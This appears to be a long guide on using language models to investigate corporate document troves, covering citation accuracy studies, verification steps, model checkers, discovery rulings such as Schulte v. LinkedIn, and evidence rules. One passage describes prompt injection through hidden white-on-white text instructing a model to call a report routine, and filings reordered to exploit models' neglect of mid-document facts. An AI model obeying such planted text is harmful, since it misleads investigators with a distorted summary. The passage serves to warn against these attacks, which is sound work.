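In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models quote a source accurately but the quotation doesn't support the claim. They gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines and 222 questions, and told them to follow every claim with an exact quotation. A program checked whether each quotation was in the cited section. Another model then judged whether the quotations alone supported the whole claim, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

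| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% |

The typical failure was to add a detail missing from the quoted text. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, but the passage it quoted gave the dose and the purpose but no starting week.

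A claim can be true even if the quotation attached to it lacks one of the claim's details. Of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims, 347 included a detail that the quotation did not support, but a second search of the sections the model had read found support for 316 of them. Another 54 claims, about 8 percent of the total, had more serious errors. They made a recommendation stronger than the guideline did, applied it to more people, or presented an association as a cause. Similar errors matter when a model reads a company's files, such as changing "may" to "will" or applying a statement about one factory to all of them. Nearly all of the model's claims had a genuine quotation attached.

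Medical guidelines are probably an easy test, because they are meant to be unambiguous and the researchers chose questions that the text could answer. Office email is less clear and less complete.

Links without quotations are less reliable still, at least on the open web. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations by ten models that could search the internet, and judged that 30.6 percent misrepresented the cited page. The rate varied by model, from about 12 to 45 percent. In most of these cases the claim was not on the page at all, whereas Zhang's team found mostly partial support. One likely reason is that a model that has to copy out a sentence must stay close to the source, while it can attach a link to any claim.

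In the study by Das and colleagues, the best system on privacy-law questions made about 18 claims per answer, and only 1.5 percent of them lacked support. But one answer in five contained at least one unsupported claim. Half of those answers contained exactly one, which is easy to miss among about 17 supported ones.

### Documents written for a machine reader

The writer of a document can also encourage a model's errors. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies now draft their public filings so that AI tools are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. It names no such company. Its main evidence comes from Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, who runs a class exercise on the technique. Students reorder the paragraphs of a company's annual report, without rewriting them, to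 get a more favourable response from a model that neglects the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the effect.

In a long document, a model may fail to use a fact even when it can retrieve it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, wrote a realistic risk disclosure, such as a settlement payment, for each of 12 US companies and placed it in text from company filings. They then asked a model for an investment judgement and compared its answers with those it gave when neutral text was in the same place. In a 2,000-token document, the disclosure raised the model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. By 32,000 tokens, the effect was indistinguishable from noise, but even at 128,000 tokens the model could retrieve the facts for all 12 companies when asked directly.

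Stronger models kept the effect in longer documents, though a more capable commercial model also lost it at full length. Splitting the document into pieces and summarising each one removed the effect even in the shortest documents, because the summaries left the disclosure out.

An investigator who asks a model whether a file mentions a settlement may get the right answer, then get an overall assessment of the company that doesn't take the settlement into account. If models make this mistake with company documents in general, a firm in a lawsuit could hand over one damaging memo among thousands of routine ones and weaken the memo's effect on a model's conclusions without withholding it.

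Staff who wrote memos in the 1970s did not have AI readers in mind, so deliberate drafting of this kind is a concern mainly in documents from the past few years. But a company that expects opposing lawyers to use a model has the same motive to adapt its style that led cigarette makers to write guarded memos. Liu and Liu cite earlier research showing that companies had already changed how they wrote their filings once machines commonly read them.

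A cruder method is prompt injection, which means planting instructions to the model in the document itself. They can be in white letters on a white page, in tiny print or in a hidden column of a spreadsheet, where a person would not notice them but text-extraction software may pick them up. Cutting off the model's outside connections does not protect against an instruction to describe a report as routine, because the instruction changes the summary itself, and the reader sees only what appears to be a summary of a routine document. Any such text an investigator finds is worth preserving as evidence that someone expected a machine to read the file, though that person may be the source or a forger and not the company.

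## Checking a finding before it is published or filed

Someone has to verify a model's answer about a company's records before a newspaper publishes it or a lawyer files it. ProPublica treats anything an AI tool produces as unverified source material, much as reporters treat a tip from a stranger. Most of the checking is ordinary reporting, but a few checks look for mistakes that people rarely make.

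### From a lead to a claim

An investigator can take each lead through seven steps:

1. Search the text of the files for every quotation, word for word.
2. Open the original file and find the passage on the page.
3. Read the whole document, or the whole email thread with its attachments and later replies.
4. Identify the author and the date, and find out whether the document was a draft, a final version or one that the company later replaced.
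5. Search the trove for documents that contradict the claim.
6. Confirm the claim with evidence from outside the trove.
7. Put the claim to the company and allow time for an answer.

The first step is to search the source for the quoted words, which takes minutes and would have prevented some of the worst recent mistakes. Peter Vandermeersch, a senior journalist at the publisher Mediahuis, quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists as if from a Columbia Journalism Review special issue on the future of journalism. One of the eight wrote in the magazine that none of them appeared in the issue, so a search would have exposed all eight quotations. A reporter who went through Vandermeersch's newsletter found invented quotations in 15 of its 53 posts. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Mediahuis suspended him.

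A failed search doesn't prove that a model invented a quotation, because the scanning software may have misread the words. The Internet Archive's text version of *Full accounts made up to 31 December 2013*, from Trump International Golf Club Scotland, has "SCOTUND" for "Scotland" and "£nll" for "£nil". In the next year's accounts, the director Allen Weisselberg appears as "Welsselberg". The investigator should search for a shorter phrase and then look at the page images. If nobody can find the words on any page, they should not appear in quotation marks.

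A name on a document is not enough to identify its author. ICIJ's *Offshore Leaks Database* warns that many people and companies have the same or similar names, and recommends confirming identities from addresses or other details. A document can also be superseded after someone copies it. Companies House's *Company Overview for GOLF RECREATION SCOTLAND LIMITED (SC469689)*, the UK register's page for the parent company of Trump's Turnberry resort, shows group accounts for 2020 filed on December 24, 2021 and an amended version filed six days later. A set of files copied between those dates would contain only the original version.

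For the fifth step, the investigator should ask the model for evidence against the claim, such as test results that cleared the valve or a reply correcting an earlier email. The investigator should do this in a fresh session, because a model that has just argued for a finding is a poor choice to look for evidence against it. The outside confirmation also has to be independent. Five newspapers that quote the same company filing count as one confirmation, and they confirm only what is in the filing, not whether it is accurate.

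The company's answer may supply an innocent explanation that the trove lacks, though a request that quotes the document can expose the source.

### A loss of "£1.650k"

Hagar and colleagues tested a laptop system on documents about Trump's Scottish golf course. The system wrote that "the company incurred a loss of £1.650k" in 2015 and, in the same sentence, gave the company's total equity as a deficit of "£13,682k". The citation key 7db3cb:0 appeared next to the claim.

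The software splits the documents into passages and computes a hash from their text to make a citation key. The model copies the key into its report, and a reporter can look it up in the system's index to find the passage. The six characters before the colon look like the start of a hash, and the last digit is probably a position. Six such characters allow about 16.8 million codes, which is plenty for this collection of 292 documents. A large trove needs longer keys, because with 5,000 hashed items there would be about an even chance that two had the same code, and with 100,000 there would be roughly 300 clashing pairs.

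A hash also changes if anyone rescans the page or splits the text differently, so the newsroom has to keep the index the keys refer to for as long as it may need to defend the story.

The full stop in the loss figure can be read in two ways. If it is a decimal point, the company lost 1.65 thousand pounds, or £1,650. If it stands for a comma, the company lost 1,650 thousand pounds, or £1.65 million. The second reading is more likely, because "£13,682k" uses a comma and a golf resort is unlikely to have lost only £1,650. But the error could have come from the accounts, the scan or the model, and a reporter can only find out which by following the key to the passage and then opening the page.

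The sentence also doesn't name the company. Readers would assume it meant the Aberdeen course, since that is the subject of the collection. The Aberdeen company's 2013 accounts make it unlikely that the sentence refers to that company. They give amounts to the pound, not in thousands, and show a deficit of £7,480,639 at the end of that year. STV News' *Donald Trump's Scots golf courses lose nearly £9.5m in year* gives the company's next two losses as £1.13 million and £1.09 million. These bring the deficit to about £9.7 million at the end of 2015, well short of £13.7 million.

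The figure fits Turnberry better. Smith (2016), in *Donald Trump Hasn’t Stopped the Bleeding at His Golf Courses*, reported a 2015 loss there of £1.65 million before amortisation, depreciation and foreign exchange. The Caterer's *Donald Trump's Scottish resorts report losses of £8.4m* separates the resort's loss from that of its parent company. The published figures for the year differ widely:

| Business | Loss in 2015 | What the figure covers |
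|---|---|---|
| Turnberry | £1.65 million | Before amortisation, depreciation and foreign exchange |
| Turnberry resort alone | £1.4 million | Before tax |
| Turnberry, apparently with its parent company | £8.39 million | Reported loss |
| Aberdeenshire course | £1.09 million | Reported loss |

If the model's figure is the first one in the table, the model left out the words that say what the figure excludes. A reporter who corrected only the punctuation would still have printed a loss about a fifth the size of Turnberry's reported £8.39 million loss. To settle the matter, the reporter should check the accounts filed by both SLC Turnberry Limited and its parent company. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for SLC TURNBERRY LIMITED (SC177810)*, the company's 2015 accounts reached the register on October 10, 2016, the day before newspapers began reporting the losses.

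Turnberry closed for a refurbishment in September 2015, and Smith links its loss to the closure. A story about a failing resort would have to include that explanation.

### What to write down

The reporter should record each AI step at the time, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model, exact version and settings | The provider may have replaced the model |
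| Full prompt, and the files or passages the model received | Shows whether the model had the decisive document |
| Date and unedited output | Shows whether someone reworded the claim afterwards |
| Citation key, original file name, page and hash | Lets anyone find the passage again |
| Name of the checker, date and verdict | Shows who opened the file and what they concluded |

Hagar and colleagues' system logs its plans, reports and model versions automatically, but a person still has to add the last row. The log needs the same protection as the documents, because the prompts reveal what the team suspects and sometimes what the source said.

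Running the same prompt again may give a different answer. The model's output is partly random, its version may have changed, and new files in the index can change which passages the software retrieves.

Differences between runs of a model matter more for some claims than for others. If a story quotes a memo and two people have read the original, it makes no difference whether the model would find the memo again. For a story that counts memos, the newsroom should save the model's label for every document and publish a range if a second run gives a different count.

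### Checking everything, a sample, or with a second model

It is safest to check every finding, as ICIJ's journalists did for the Implant Files, and any finding that accuses a named person or company should be checked.

Checking a random sample of findings gives an estimate of the error rate but doesn't identify errors in the unchecked findings. If a model produces 200 findings and a reporter checks 50 at random without finding a mistake, up to ten of the 200 could still be wrong, at 95 percent confidence. That may be acceptable for a chart of how often a topic came up each year, if the error rate is stated, but not for 200 separate accusations.

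A second model can check every finding cheaply, but it catches some kinds of error far better than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which planted errors in chains of reasoning, models caught every contradiction and 95.6 percent of hallucinations, but only 28.4 percent of omissions. People also found omissions the hardest to spot. A model checking the Turnberry sentence would therefore probably notice an invented number, but could easily overlook that "before depreciation" was missing.

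Checking claims against source documents seems harder. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared Astra, a leading language model, with Jev, a much cheaper program that judges claims without writing any text. On 495 claims, both scored about 73 to 74 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50. Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims. Sending it only the 30 percent of claims for which Jev's confidence was lowest cut the cost to $2.92, but the rate of false claims accepted rose by about five percentage points. The first author runs a company that sells claim checking, and so has an interest in cheap methods looking good. Even so, the results suggest accuracy is a bigger obstacle than price.

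Two models that agree can both be wrong. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models judged the same claims, and both models accepted 13.3 percent of the false ones. At that rate, if a newsroom had 40 false leads, about five would get past both models. It helps to use models from different companies. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1 percent on research tasks. One common mistake was to treat partial evidence as if it fully met a requirement. A model checking a finding could make the same mistake by accepting a quotation that supports only half the claim.

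Model checkers also raise many false alarms. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counted the errors that models reported in AI-generated work. When a model reviewed its own work, 374 of its reports were right (about 25 percent) and 1,106 were wrong. Reviews by a different model were only slightly more accurate, at 28 percent, and labelled 55 percent of their false alarms critical or major, compared with 28 percent in same-model reviews. A person who read only the reports marked serious would still spend much of their time on false alarms.

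A newsroom can choose whether its checks lean toward rejecting true findings or accepting false ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checker designed to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a small fixed share of correct ones. A reporter about to publish might accept a checker that rejects a larger share of true findings, since printing a false finding usually does more harm than losing a true one. A reporter still looking for leads should use a more lenient one, because a strict checker may reject an important memo.

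On this evidence, a second model is useful for deciding which findings people should check first, but it should not be the last check on anything that names a company.

### Standards for publishing, filing and research

In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to show only that the publisher was careless. In England, the publisher normally has to prove that the statement is substantially true, or that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. A newsroom that knows models' summaries can contain fabrications, but prints one without opening the file, would have a weak defense in either country.

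A lawsuit can begin with less proof than a news story, because discovery comes later. A lawyer who signs a complaint in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have evidence. The complaint may also include claims that are likely to gain support through discovery, as long as it identifies them. A lawyer could therefore file a case based on two suggestive emails, while a newspaper would wait for a second source before publishing them. This leeway does not excuse misquoting a document the lawyer already has. Accusations of fraud must also specify details such as who said what and when, so the lawyer still has to establish the author and date.

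Academic research has no comparable legal threshold, but other researchers need to be able to follow the method and judge its error rate. One misread memo among 500 may not change a finding about how a company's language shifted over a decade, but a model that consistently misses handwritten notes could. A historian who builds an argument on a single memo has to check it as carefully as a reporter would.

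### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Some evidence suggests that checking offsets part of the time language models save. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* calls verification "the expensive step" now that software can produce papers faster than people can referee them. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that checking is becoming the largest use of lawyers' time on AI-drafted documents, while clients resist paying for the drafting. Investigations may gain even less. CNTI's *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* (2026) notes that each investigation is highly individual, which limits productivity gains and economies of scale.

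Redgrave's comparison on the opioid documents is the best measurement of the time saved once checking is counted. aiR would still have saved the team 70 to 75 percent of its time after people had read everything it flagged. The gain was larger in the Implant Files, where software found 2,100 deaths in eight million records. Checking those deaths was a lot of work, but no newsroom could have read all the records to find them.

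Some of the time spent checking a model's leads would be needed even without the model. Suppose a model produces 300 leads, and it takes five minutes to match each quotation and open the original. That comes to 25 hours. If ten leads survive and each needs two days of interviews and records requests, the team spends another 20 working days on them. It would also have spent those 20 days on ten memos found by hand, so using the model adds the 25 hours, most of which goes on rejecting bad leads.

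If the investigator asks for a finished report with 20 claims, it may take longer to check than to write, because the checker has to trace each part of a sentence back to its source when the sentence combines several documents. A list of quotations with file names is much faster to check.

People also skip checks that are more trouble than a mistake would be. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-written briefs because courts have sanctioned those who filed invented citations, which makes skipping the check the worse choice. No judge reads every news article, and the person misquoted may be the first to notice an error. Scott Shambaugh, the engineer misquoted in the Ars Technica case, pointed out the error himself, according to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*.

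### Telling readers

Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) said that the invented quotations broke the site's existing written AI policy. A policy works better when someone other than the author has to check the work. Undark's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* requires reporters to verify anything they get from an AI tool against original sources, and the magazine's research team then fact-checks the draft.

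Policies also differ on what readers should know. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) offers wording that makes journalists responsible for everything they publish and says they "strive to verify" AI-generated material that readers see. ProPublica promises to disclose AI use when it plays a meaningful role in the reporting, which leaves editors to decide what counts as meaningful. A useful test is whether the claim depends on the model's judgement. A count of memos labelled by a model depends on that judgement, so readers need to know its error rate. A memo that a model found and two reporters then read is much like one found by keyword search.

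Speakers at the GIJN meeting recommended publishing methods and limitations, and separating AI-assisted analysis from verified findings. This takes more detail than "we used AI." In an invented case, the note could read: "A language model sorted 40,000 emails by topic. Reporters read every email quoted here in full. About 900 files were too damaged to read."

The note can also endanger a source. A company may be able to work out which folder leaked from the number of files, their dates or the search terms. The source should see the wording before publication, and the newsroom can round the numbers or leave them out.

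## What courts ask of AI-assisted review and of the documents it finds

When a lawyer uses a model on company documents, the other side may object in court to how the model chose which documents to hand over in discovery, or argue that a jury should not see a particular document or AI output. Judges have so far let companies use models to choose documents with little oversight. The law on using a model's output as evidence is much less settled, because the rules of evidence assume that evidence comes from a human witness or a record that somebody kept.

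### How judges came to accept software

In 2012 Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York, became the first judge to approve technology-assisted review, in the sex-discrimination lawsuit *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Peck wrote that lawyers should seriously consider the method for large document collections where it could save a lot in legal fees, and that they no longer had to fear being the "guinea pig".

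Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, looks back on the ruling and says that approval of the software depended on lawyers following a reasonable process, checking its quality and keeping the cost in proportion to the case. The defendant had also agreed to show the plaintiffs the documents it used to train the software, so they could object to particular labels.

Reviewers who use a language model usually have no training set to show anyone. In January 2026, two lawyers at Winston & Strawn wrote in LegalTech News' *Guardrails Before Greenlights* that no US court had yet found it reasonable to rely on generative AI to decide which documents are responsive. They expected people to keep making those decisions throughout the year. A federal court in California took up the subject within six months.

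### Schulte v. LinkedIn

Subscribers to LinkedIn Premium, the paid version of LinkedIn, sued the company in January 2022, accusing it of monopolising its market and overcharging them. By 2026 the two sides were arguing about LinkedIn's internal files. An earlier order in the case, on exchanging electronic documents, required each side to disclose whether it would use technology-assisted review to screen out non-responsive documents.

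On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings (combinations of keywords) that it would run on the files of 19 custodians, the people whose files it had agreed to search. Documents that matched a string would go to aiR for Review, the Relativity tool from the opioid comparison. When the plaintiffs asked for more information, LinkedIn said that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final decision on whether each document was responsive, and that people would check samples from each category aiR assigned. The tool had 204,444 documents to review.

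The plaintiffs then made three requests to Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who refused them all in an order entered on July 1. The reasons below come from *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) and ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

| Request | Why Beeler refused it |
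|---|---|
| Stop LinkedIn from using search strings before aiR | The plaintiffs had not shown that any of the 25 strings was too narrow |
| Make LinkedIn run aiR on all the custodians' files | The files came to several terabytes, which would be expensive to process, host and check |
| Make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking aiR | The existing order required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using such software, and the plaintiffs had identified no specific deficiency in what they received |

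The court refused to order any disclosure of error rates because of a general rule against "discovery on discovery", meaning an investigation of how the other side searched its files. Judges allow it only when the party asking can point to a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs' only evidence was the figure of 204,444 documents, and a large number of documents doesn't show that any are missing.

The plaintiffs never objected to aiR making the final decisions. Peck calls *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role, but Beeler did not have to rule on whether the tool was accurate enough for it. The order also does not bind other courts. It is therefore weak support for a party whose opponent challenges the tool and has evidence of its mistakes.

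Beeler left the plaintiffs a way to challenge the search strings by telling the two sides to discuss them within 21 days and allowing them to return to court if they could not agree. ComplexDiscovery knew of no further order as of early August.

The search strings may affect what the plaintiffs receive more than the model does. Suppose the strings pick up 80 percent of LinkedIn's responsive documents and aiR finds 88 percent of those, its recall on the opioid documents. The plaintiffs would then get about 70 percent. LinkedIn's quality checks cover only documents aiR has read, so they could not detect the 20 percent the strings missed.

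### Why judges leave the choice to the company

Most of the published commentary on *Schulte* comes from law firms that represent companies and from firms that sell review software, and most of it welcomes the ruling. Their best argument is that a model should not have to meet a stricter standard than the methods it replaces. US rules have never required a lawyer to read every document, only to sign a certification that they made a reasonable inquiry. If judges demanded error rates only from companies that use AI, some companies would go back to teams of contract reviewers, whose error rates nobody asks for. In the opioid comparison, the team of reviewers found only 64 percent of the responsive documents.

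Companies know their own files best, and a dispute about search methods can cost more than the missing documents are worth. Toal and colleagues, lawyers at Paul Weiss, think a company with a sound and well-tested process should not have to open that process to inspection just because its opponent dislikes it.

Companies' opponents argue that they should be able to ask for wider searches because AI makes review cheaper. According to Holland & Knight (2026), prosecutors sometimes insist that a company apply generative AI to its files before narrowing them with search terms. The law firm replies that collecting and storing large amounts of data is still expensive and that companies adopt AI to cut costs, not to widen the search. LinkedIn's case supports that reply, since two of the 19 custodians together had about 800 gigabytes of files. But Beeler ruled only on those volumes, and a judge in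 a case with fewer files could reasonably decide that a cheap model makes a wider search fair.

### Gaps the other side cannot see

ComplexDiscovery points out the rule's main weakness, which is that only the company that holds the files can measure elusion, because only it has the documents it set aside. The plaintiffs must therefore show that something is missing before they can see the figures they need to check whether anything is.

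The cost argument is also much weaker for error rates than for terabytes of extra files. LinkedIn's people were already checking samples of aiR's decisions, so estimating elusion from those samples would probably have taken little extra effort. And a company can be wrong about its own review in good faith, as the reviewers in the opioid comparison were.

The LinkedIn plaintiffs could read the 25 search strings, notice a missing code name and propose another string. They could not review the instructions given to aiR in the same way, because the disclosures that Beeler described did not include them.

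A party can avoid this problem by negotiating for the information at the start. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) contrasts LinkedIn's case with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in the same federal district. A week earlier, the parties in *Cerebras* had agreed to share their prompts, validation calculations and elusion rates. They also agreed that a side using search terms before a model would say so, compare the results with and without the terms, and let the other side sample the documents the terms had excluded. The LinkedIn parties had negotiated their rules in 2023 and never updated them for generative AI.

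A requesting party should ask for the estimated recall as well as the elusion figure, and for the sample used to estimate both. It may not get them. A company suing another company can offer its own figures in return, but a group of subscribers has few documents and so little to offer.

The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal has been more cautious. In December 2025, in *Gormsen v. Meta Platforms*, it neither required nor forbade AI-assisted review. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, cited by ComplexDiscovery, the tribunal did not regard the technology as experimental or generally inappropriate where it supplements human review under rigorous checks, but doubted that language models would cope with a case that complex. LinkedIn's arrangement, in which people checked only samples, gives human review a smaller role than that.

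### Finding gaps in what a company hands over

A requesting party can use a model on the documents it has received to look for the specific deficiency that a judge will want. The Winston & Strawn lawyers consider this a lower-risk use of AI, because nobody has to certify that the reading was complete. Any protective order still limits which model the party can use. Several searches are worth running:

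1. Software rebuilds the email threads and lists the missing messages.
2. A model extracts each mention of another document, such as "the deck I sent on Tuesday", and a person looks for it.
3. A script counts each custodian's emails by month and flags sudden drops.
4. A model lists the nicknames and code names that staff used for the subject, and a person compares them with the company's search strings.
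5. The party compares the documents with those from other sources, such as regulators, business partners and public archives.

The comparison with other sources can give the strongest evidence. If a business partner hands over an email from the company that the company did not produce, the requesting party knows that a responsive document is missing. The list of code names lets the party propose specific new search strings, as Beeler told the plaintiffs to do.

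Many apparent gaps have innocent explanations. A missing message may be privileged, irrelevant or a duplicate, or the company may have deleted it under a routine policy years before the lawsuit. A person should check each gap before the party complains to a judge.

Two other rulings in the same order show how precise the evidence must be. The plaintiffs wanted text messages from all 19 custodians. Their best example was a screenshot of texts about topics for a quarterly business review. Beeler refused because LinkedIn had already handed over the final papers for that review and the texts probably added nothing. The plaintiffs also wanted an in-house lawyer's files to fill a gap left by an executive whose files LinkedIn had not preserved. Beeler called the gap speculative, partly because LinkedIn was already searching the files of two of the executive's supervisors.

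The plaintiffs had to meet different legal tests for these requests, and the agreed rules excluded text messages unless there was good cause. Even so, three missing messages about a central event that no other document covers will probably persuade a judge more readily than a list of 300 about no particular event.

### Proving that a document is what it appears to be

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a responsive document as evidence must authenticate it by giving enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. This is a low bar. It may be enough that a witness recognises the document, that it contains details only the real author would have known, or that the company handed it over.

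Rule 902 lists items that need no witness to authenticate them. Since 2017 it has covered digital records that a qualified person certifies in writing. Rule 902(13) applies to records that a computer system generates, such as a server log. Rule 902(14) applies to copies of files, for which the person usually certifies that the copy and the original have the same hash. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to object.

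An investigator who recorded hashes when the files arrived can show in court that an exhibit is the same file they received, but not that its contents are true. Similarly, Furman (2026) notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that an opponent can still attack computer-generated records as unreliable after someone has certified them. Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules.

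### Hearsay and business records

Even an authentic document may be hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Judges normally exclude hearsay because the opposing party could not cross-examine the person making the statement.

A party suing a company can get around the hearsay rule in several ways. A statement by the company's own employee, about a matter within that employee's job, is admissible against the company. In the invented email, Dana Reyes, a regional salesperson, blamed the V2 valve for the leaks, and the company could argue that a salesperson's job did not include diagnosing valves. The plaintiffs could still offer the email to prove that its recipient had been warned, because that does not depend on whether Reyes was right. The company could not use the rule on employee statements to bring in its own staff's reassuring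 emails.

The business-records exception allows courts to admit routine records. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record at or near the time it happened, and the business must have made such records regularly. A custodian or another qualified person must testify to this or certify it. Test logs and order ledgers usually qualify, but an employee's angry email usually does not. If an email quotes a customer's complaint, the quotation needs a separate justification to be admitted.

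Prosecutors sometimes fail to meet these requirements. Furman's report mentions recent federal cases in which they used business records to try to prove that a person belonged to a Native American tribe, but did not satisfy the exception. A spreadsheet in a trove could also fail to satisfy it if nobody can say who kept the spreadsheet or why. An investigator who wants to use such a file in court should look early for someone who can explain this.

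### Leaked documents in court

US courts may accept a document even if someone took it without permission. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let federal prosecutors use papers that private individuals had taken from a businessman's office, because no government official had taken part. Judges can still punish a party that helped take documents or broke a court order, and can make that party return privileged documents. David Egilman, who passed on Eli Lilly's secret Zyprexa files, later paid the company $100,000 to settle.

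A leaked document is harder to authenticate because the company is unlikely to certify it. A lawyer can show the document to its supposed author and ask about it under oath, or rely on a valid email signature. Obtaining the company's own copy is usually better, and the lawyer can request it in discovery by the leaked memo's date, author and title. If the company doesn't produce the memo, the lawyer can point to a specific deficiency in the production, which the LinkedIn plaintiffs could not do. If such an exact request could expose the source, the lawyer should word it more broadly.

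A company may claim that a leaked memo is an AI forgery. Furman's committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for such claims. The company would first have to present evidence of fabrication, and the party offering the memo would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognised the memo would not normally be enough to show this. Evidence like Meta's, about when someone had created the fake website in The Wire's story, would probably meet the company's initial burden.

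The committee has not formally proposed the rule, because judges seldom encounter deepfakes. Only fifteen judges who answered a Federal Judicial Center survey had dealt with them. Under existing law, a company already needs more than a general suspicion to challenge a document as fake. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court agreed that jurors should not see a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case.

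### Why a model's summary is not proof

A lawyer can use a memo that a model found without proving that the model's search was reliable, because the memo itself is the evidence. The same rules apply to it as to a memo that a paralegal found. A party normally has to produce a document or a copy to prove what it says, so a model's summary of the memo is usually not enough. The summary is also not a business record, because the company did not make it in the course of its work.

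When the documents are too numerous for a jury to read, Rule 1006 allows a chart or summary if the other side can examine the originals. A model could draft one, but someone must be able to show that it is accurate.

Some claims rest on how the model classified documents, such as a count of memos that raised a safety concern, or a statement that none did. An expert witness can present such a count under Rule 702, which requires sufficient data, reliable methods and reliable application of those methods to the case. The expert would need to explain the written standard used to classify the memos, the sample that people checked and the estimated recall. Opposing counsel could expose a vague standard or a tiny sample on cross-examination.

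The rules are less clear when no expert testifies, for example when a paralegal runs the model and prints the count without knowing how the system works. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a model. The committee regards a model's output as closer to expert opinion.

### Proposed Rule 707

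The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. Under the version it revised in May 2026, a party that offers AI output without an expert would have to meet the same reliability standards as an expert witness. It would ordinarily still have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

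The law firm Proskauer says the proposal would extend to AI-assisted discovery tools. The revised text covers only output that a party offers as evidence, so it would apply to a model's count of memos but probably not to a memo that the model found.

The committee had voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish an earlier version for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad, and the revised version refers to artificial intelligence instead.

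On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised version for comment and to consult technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any form of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether Rules 707 and 901(c) are needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI rules.

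Ontario may adopt rules on AI-generated evidence sooner. In *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, Wilbur (2026) reported in early November that the province's Civil Rules Committee had draft rules on such evidence and on deepfakes, and expected to release the text that month.

Rule 707 is not in force, but the committee's draft note is a useful guide to what a judge may ask about a model's count, including whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether the other side has learned enough about how it works. A party that used a model only to choose documents could keep its instructions and error rates private, as LinkedIn did. If it also wanted a jury to believe the model's count, it would probably have to disclose both.

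## Investigating AI developers through leaked and court-released records

Many of the internal AI company records that outsiders can read became public through lawsuits, and reporters obtained others from insiders. No settlement has yet produced a public archive of these records like the one for the opioid industry, so investigators have to collect them from court dockets and news reports.

### The exhibits in Musk's case against OpenAI

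Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival, xAI. He sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its non-profit mission, and obtained the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in discovery. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reports that Brockman wrote the title's question days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* quotes another entry: "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that in planning documents from early 2023, also exhibits in the case, Microsoft targeted a $92 billion return on its investment of about $13 billion in OpenAI.

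OpenAI answered in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk had quoted the journal selectively, and it set his filing beside longer extracts from Brockman's notes. According to the filing, in 2017 Musk wanted OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic". In the longer extract, he also talked about turning the non-profit into a B-corp or C-corp, both kinds of for-profit company.

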